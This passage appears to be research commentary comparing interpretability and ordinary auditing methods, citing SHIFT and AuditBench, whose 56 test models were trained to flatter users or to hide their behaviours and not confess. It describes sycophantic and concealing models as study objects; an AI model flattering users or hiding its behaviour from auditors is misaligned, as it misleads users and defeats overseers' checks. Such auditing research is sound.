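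Greenblatt and Marks disagree less than they seem to, because a method can find the truth without convincing a company's board. But Marks's best example, SHIFT, partly supports Greenblatt, because the most convincing evidence for it is that the edited classifier did better on held-out biographies. Similarly, the SAE in AuditBench was useful because it prompted questions whose answers anyone could read.

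*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers the rule of thumb that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary methods when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect. Consistent with this, chat alone reliably exposed the AuditBench models that flattered users, so activations had little to add. Interpretability tools lowered the success rate on the models trained most strictly not to confess, even though such tools should be most useful where chat fails. The investigator was a small model from 2025, and it often misread good evidence. A stronger investigator with newer tools that translate activations into text might do better on the same 56 models, which Sheshadri and colleagues have released.
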